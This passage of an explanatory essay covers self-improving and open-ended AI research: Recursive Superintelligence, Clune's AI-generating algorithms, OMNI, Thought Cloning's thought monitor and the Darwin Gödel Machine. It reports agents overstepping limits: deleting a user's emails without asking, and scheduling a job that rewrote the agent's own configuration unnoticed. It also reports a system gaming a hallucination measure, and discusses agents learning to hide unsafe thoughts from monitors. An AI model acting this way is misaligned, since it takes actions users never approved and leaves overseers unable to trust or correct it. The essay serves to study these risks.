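Two other OpenClaw incidents are more relevant. One agent began deleting a user's emails after the software that condenses its memory dropped an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues call such agents precursors because they aren't fully open-ended, but the second case shows how an agent can drift from the version people checked.

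The safeguards they suggest are limits on how much each artifact may differ from the last, cheap monitors that pass doubtful cases to better ones, and overseers that evolve alongside the system. They present these as research directions, not complete solutions.

Both papers call for safety research to start now and for people to be able to follow and interrupt the process. Both also say that open-ended methods can make AI safer, and Sheth and colleagues cite Rainbow Teaming as an example. They differ over timing. Hughes and colleagues would develop capability and safety together, and they expect open-ended discovery to help humanity manage the risks of ASI. Sheth and colleagues want the risks examined before large-scale deployment, and they don't accept good behaviour in controlled experiments as evidence that a system will regulate itself.

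### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive Superintelligence, a company built on these ideas, came out of stealth in May 2026 with Rocktäschel and Clune among its co-founders. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) put its value at $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 staff. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. Google's venture capital arm, GV, and Greycroft led the investment, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part.

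The company is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the systems that carry out the next round of improvement. It then wants to apply the method to other sciences. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence" and says that open-ended algorithms will drive it. Rocktäschel invoked the novelist Stanisław Lem's "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. In the terms of his 2024 paper, a system at that point stops being learnable for human observers. A company that wants to get past the barrier therefore has to find a way to help people keep up, or give up the human learnability that he and his co-authors had made central to safety.

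In July 2026 Recursive agreed to spend $410 million on computing from Amazon over several years. That is nearly two-thirds of what it had raised, and the company calls it the smallest such deal it will sign (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS*, Socher said that the company's automated research system "can outperform years of human optimization" and that its advantage would compound as the research loops ran on their own. In October Recursive released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop and was built largely by the company's own AI (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). Flint shows that the system can do much of the work of building a model. To show that the improvement is recursive, the company would need to show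 that each version of the system is better than the last at producing its successor.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made an outside estimate for Anthropic, a much larger company. It judged that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. A doubling of speed is a large effect, but it could come from a single improvement in AI tools, without each round of improvement speeding up the next.

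Amazon's announcement says Recursive's AI runs experiments on how to "safely improve itself". GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* credits the founders with a commitment to safety and lists rainbow teaming among the team's achievements. Amazon is a supplier and GV an investor, so their descriptions are weak evidence of what the company does. Rainbow Teaming would be useful to Recursive, but the 39% success rate against a retrained model suggests that it would take a lot of work. A system that keeps changing itself would need a new search after every change, and the models that write and judge the attacks would have to keep up with it.

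Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks researchers lack even a clear framework for predicting what recursive self-improvement would lead to. He treats the decision to start it as a game theory problem, because each developer has to choose while another faces the same choice.

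## Jeff Clune, January 2025: AI-generating algorithms and his worries about safety

Jeff Clune had spent seven years arguing for AI that produces better AI when Recursive Superintelligence announced itself in 2026. When he talked to Scarfe, he was a professor at the University of British Columbia and an adviser to Google DeepMind. He had also been a founding member of Uber AI Labs and a research manager at OpenAI, according to a conference profile, SCAI's *Jeff CLUNE* (2025).

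In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls the usual search for separate building blocks of intelligence the manual path. He lists more than 50 candidate blocks and notes that the most ambitious attempts to combine such blocks had used about six to thirteen. An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would find and combine them by itself.

Clune thinks an AI-generating algorithm needs three "pillars". The first is a search for the neural network's architecture, meaning how its units connect. The second is meta-learning, in which a system gets better at learning new tasks instead of mastering just one. The third is the automatic creation of training environments in a useful order, starting with ones suited to an untrained system. Researchers had worked on the first two for decades. Clune considered the third the hardest, and POET's obstacle courses were his group's first attempt at it.

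Clune expected this route to win largely because of what happened in computer vision. Until about 2012, engineers told programs which edges and textures to look for. Then networks that learned their own features from data overtook those programs. He expected learning to replace hand design for whole AI systems too, once computing became cheap enough. He took evolution as proof that such a process can work, but evolution had a whole planet to work with, and he didn't know whether anyone could compress the process enough. He said he was highly uncertain, and he expected hand-built systems to do better in the near to middle term.

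By 2023 Clune had added a fourth pillar, training on human data, which he described in an interview that year as a way to speed up the other three. In his 2019 paper he had mentioned human data only as a possible catalyst. The addition also matters for safety, because Clune thought an AI-GA that never learned from people might produce minds much less like ours.

In 2019, Clune was already worried about what AI-GAs might produce. He wrote that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that leads to intelligence greater than ours. Progress might look slow until someone happened to combine the right ingredients with enough computing power. That person might go to bed during an experiment and wake up to find that it had worked. Clune thought this was unlikely soon and expected warning signs.

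He also expected developers to have less control over the values of an AI they had not built piece by piece. Someone who copies the competition in nature might breed an AI that is violent or deceitful, because those traits help it survive in the simulation. If such competition is the faster route, or people merely believe it is, some will be tempted to use it. Clune's 2020 paper with Ecoffet and Lehman develops the point about incentives. Clune also noted that animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence, and asked whether it would be ethical to run an algorithm whose simulated creatures might suffer too.

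### Asking a language model what is interesting

An algorithm that creates its own training tasks needs a way to choose among endless possibilities. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), including Clune and Stanley, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is new and learnable but not worth learning. Because of Goodhart's law, they doubt that any formula would still measure interestingness once a search tries to maximise its score. They instead used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people write about what interests or bores them.

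OMNI begins with learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. Tasks the agent is learning get a high weight, and so do tasks it is forgetting. The language model then looks at what the agent can already do and sorts the remaining tasks into interesting and boring. The probability of practising task *i* is

$$P(i)=\frac{m_i w_i}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight from learning progress, and $m_i$ is 1 if the model finds the task interesting and 0.001 if it doesn't.

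The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues took 15 useful tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The entries below are medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Useful tasks learned (of 15) |
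|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 |

OMNI's agent learned more tasks in total even though it seldom practised the ones GPT-3 labelled boring. GPT-3 did nearly as well as an oracle built to give the right answers. But people had designed the boring tasks to be obviously boring, and the prompt included worked examples. Recognising that a task is a repeat is much easier than telling a promising line of research from a dull one. Goodhart's law also applies to a language model's ratings, because they are a measure, and a long enough search might fill up with tasks that only a language model would rate as interesting.

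### Environments written as code

In Crafter, the researchers wrote the list of tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models both to invent the tasks and to write the environments, as Python programs for a physics simulator. The learner was a simulated R2D2 robot that could move forward and back, turn and jump.

One run started from three task descriptions, including crossing a bridge with gaps. In each round, the program picks a task from its archive at random and gives the language model the tasks most similar to it, both solved and failed. The model proposes a new task in plain English, for example crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then writes code that builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the attempt if the robot falls off. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to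 five times.

Next, a language model compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and the program discards the task if it isn't interestingly different. The robot trains on each remaining task, starting from the controller that solved the most similar earlier one. Separate code checks whether the robot has succeeded. If it hasn't, the language model revises the task, perhaps by making it easier. After several failures, the program archives the task as failed.

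After the robot learned to cross the moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both gaps and moving segments. The robot learned that too, building on the controller it already had. When the robot couldn't learn to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the model kept proposing platforms to cross but without boxes. In all, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the program rejected one as uninteresting.

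Faldor and colleagues ran the full system five times, along with versions without either the archive or the judgments of interestingness. The full system produced significantly more tasks that were interesting, suitably difficult and eventually solved. However, the comparison used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting, which favours a system that already chooses tasks that way. The check for success was also unreliable, as fifty people in a user study agreed with its results only 72.7% of the time. Some stepping stones in the archive may therefore be tasks the robot never learned.

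Machine Learning Street Talk describes the aim of this work as a "Darwin Complete" search space. Clune coined the term for a way of describing environments that can express any possible learning environment, by analogy with "Turing complete" languages, which can express any computation. OMNI-EPIC falls short because it works within a single simulator. Faldor and colleagues think it could become Darwin Complete if it were free to write any code, install and modify other simulators, or create its own.

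A system that can express every environment might never find the useful ones, since its search could generate trivial or impossible tasks forever. It would also lose the safeguard of a confined search space, and a program that can download and run any software needs much stronger containment.

### Reading an agent's thoughts

Clune's main technical hope for safety in the episode is that people can watch what an agent is thinking. In ordinary imitation learning, an agent learns to copy a demonstrator's actions. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to copy the demonstrator's thoughts at each step as well. They hope agents will one day learn this from videos of people talking through what they are doing. In their experiment, the demonstrator was a program that can solve every maze in BabyAI, a game with locked doors and coloured objects. They translated the program's internal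 plans into phrases such as "open red door to explore" and collected a million demonstrations.

The agent has two networks. One writes a thought, $th_t$, based on the mission *m*, what the agent has observed so far and its earlier thoughts. The other chooses an action, $a_t$, based on the mission, the observations and the new thought. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t\left[\alpha\log\pi_u(th_t\mid m,o_{1:t},th_{1:t-1})+\log\pi_l(a_t\mid m,o_{1:t},th_t)\right]$$

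The first term penalises thoughts that differ from the solver's, the second does the same for actions, and $\alpha$ (set to 2) balances the two. The resulting agent learned faster than one that copied only actions, and its advantage was greatest in mazes unlike those it had trained on.

The agent thinks before it acts, so a monitor can read its thoughts and halt it in time. Hu and Clune call this "Precrime Intervention". They tested it with three rules that they had not used in training. The agent was not to touch red objects, not to pick up balls or, in the hardest case, not to pick up the object its mission required. They prevented almost all the violations by halting the agent whenever its thoughts showed that it was about to break a rule. Reading the thoughts also helped them debug the agent. An early version kept switching between wrong plans, and they realised that it had trained only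 on correct thoughts and so had never practised recovering from a bad one.

This agent had no incentive to hide its plans, because the monitor played no part in its training. If developers punish an agent for unsafe thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them, much as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test. Hu and Clune warn that their method is not a complete safety solution and that an agent that imitates people may learn their false but persuasive rationalisations. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so this kind of monitor has less to read.

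### Accidents, misuse and control

In his summary of the episode, Scarfe says Clune fears that agents will cause harm by accident and that malicious people will use them for destruction. Better alignment would help with accidents, but a model that reliably does what its user wants doesn't protect against a user who wants to do harm.

Clune promises only modest progress on accidents in his papers. In 2019 he expected unintended strategies, like GenProg's empty list, to become more common as systems grew more capable. In *Thought Cloning*, he and Hu say that making an agent even as safe as a flawed human would be a major advance. That may be too low a standard, because a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, all with the same flaw.

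Misuse is the main reason to worry about open-source release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The strongest argument for release is that secrecy concentrates power in a few companies and prevents outsiders from checking their work. Clune made a similar argument in 2019, when he said he didn't want AI-GAs to remain "the secret knowledge of a few experts". But someone can consistently publish an idea and withhold a working system built on it.

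According to the summary, Clune also favours regulating the most advanced models. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Clune and others published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in Science. They want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict access to them and halt work on them if worrying abilities appear. They also ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

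Rules of this kind are practical because few companies can afford to train such models. But a regulator who examines only the model may miss what people later build around it. In 2019 Clune said one advantage of AI-GAs was that small teams could start work on them straight away, and small teams are the hardest to regulate.

Clune also wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead, alongside global agreements on alignment. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, so it makes sense for allies to act together. But a coalition that leaves out China may become one side of a race. Clune warned in 2019 that organisations might accept a dangerous method because it was faster, and governments racing against a rival would face the same temptation. The Science paper has several authors who work at Chinese universities, which shows that wider agreement is possible at least among researchers.

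### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Four months after the episode, Clune's group published *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that changes its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the new system tests its changes instead.

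Their machine starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The new agent then takes a programming test. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

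Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025 and used models of that time. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded that line.

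The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 problems used during the search, well above its 30.7% on the full test. Picking the best of many agents on a small test tends to favor some that were lucky or happened to suit those problems. The improvements were still real, because when Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both programs, it scored 19% in the original and 59.5% in the evolved one. The same model can therefore become far more capable after a regulator has examined it.

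Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and recorded every agent's ancestry. They reported no sign of malicious behaviour. When they tried using the system to reduce a language model's hallucinations, it sometimes gamed the measure instead of solving the problem. They also discussed keeping one part of such a system unmodifiable so that this part could evaluate and halt the rest.

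Later work has left fewer parts fixed. In the 2025 system, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents couldn't change them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a follow-up called Hyperagents also makes the self-modification procedure editable and improves performance in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another group's Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working. That leaves little chance to test a change before the agent uses it. Clune's own work in 2026 also includes a paper in Nature on automating AI research, and *Jeff Clune CV* lists a prize-winning paper from that year on agents that learn better designs for their own memory.

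### Why build it?

In 2019 Clune gave several reasons for encouraging research that he thought more dangerous than the alternative. He argued that new technologies have generally done more good than harm, though he admitted that this one might be an exception. He thought society could prepare better if it knew about the route and its risks. He also thought that if AI-GAs were the fastest way to general AI, somebody would build them, since he could think of few powerful technologies that people had not developed once they could. He had discussed the decision to publish at length with people who disagreed, and he urged AI-GA researchers to work on safety too.

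The weak point in this answer is that Clune promoted AI-GAs as well as warning about them. He wrote that very few scientists were working on them and that the field should move a substantial part of its investment to them. With so few people working on AI-GAs, the speed of progress depended partly on how many more he persuaded to join. Even if somebody was bound to build such a system eventually, a slower start would have left more time for safety research. Sheth and colleagues, who want the risks examined before large-scale deployment, could accept Clune's argument about inevitability and still object to his recruiting.

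His argument is stronger now that several large companies are working on self-improving AI, because one researcher staying out would delay it very little. So it matters more whether he makes the work safer by taking part. The Darwin Gödel Machine is some evidence that he does, since the researchers took precautions and published an unflattering result. But they were studying small programs that ran in isolated environments and couldn't change the language model they were built on. The researchers name retraining that model as a future direction.
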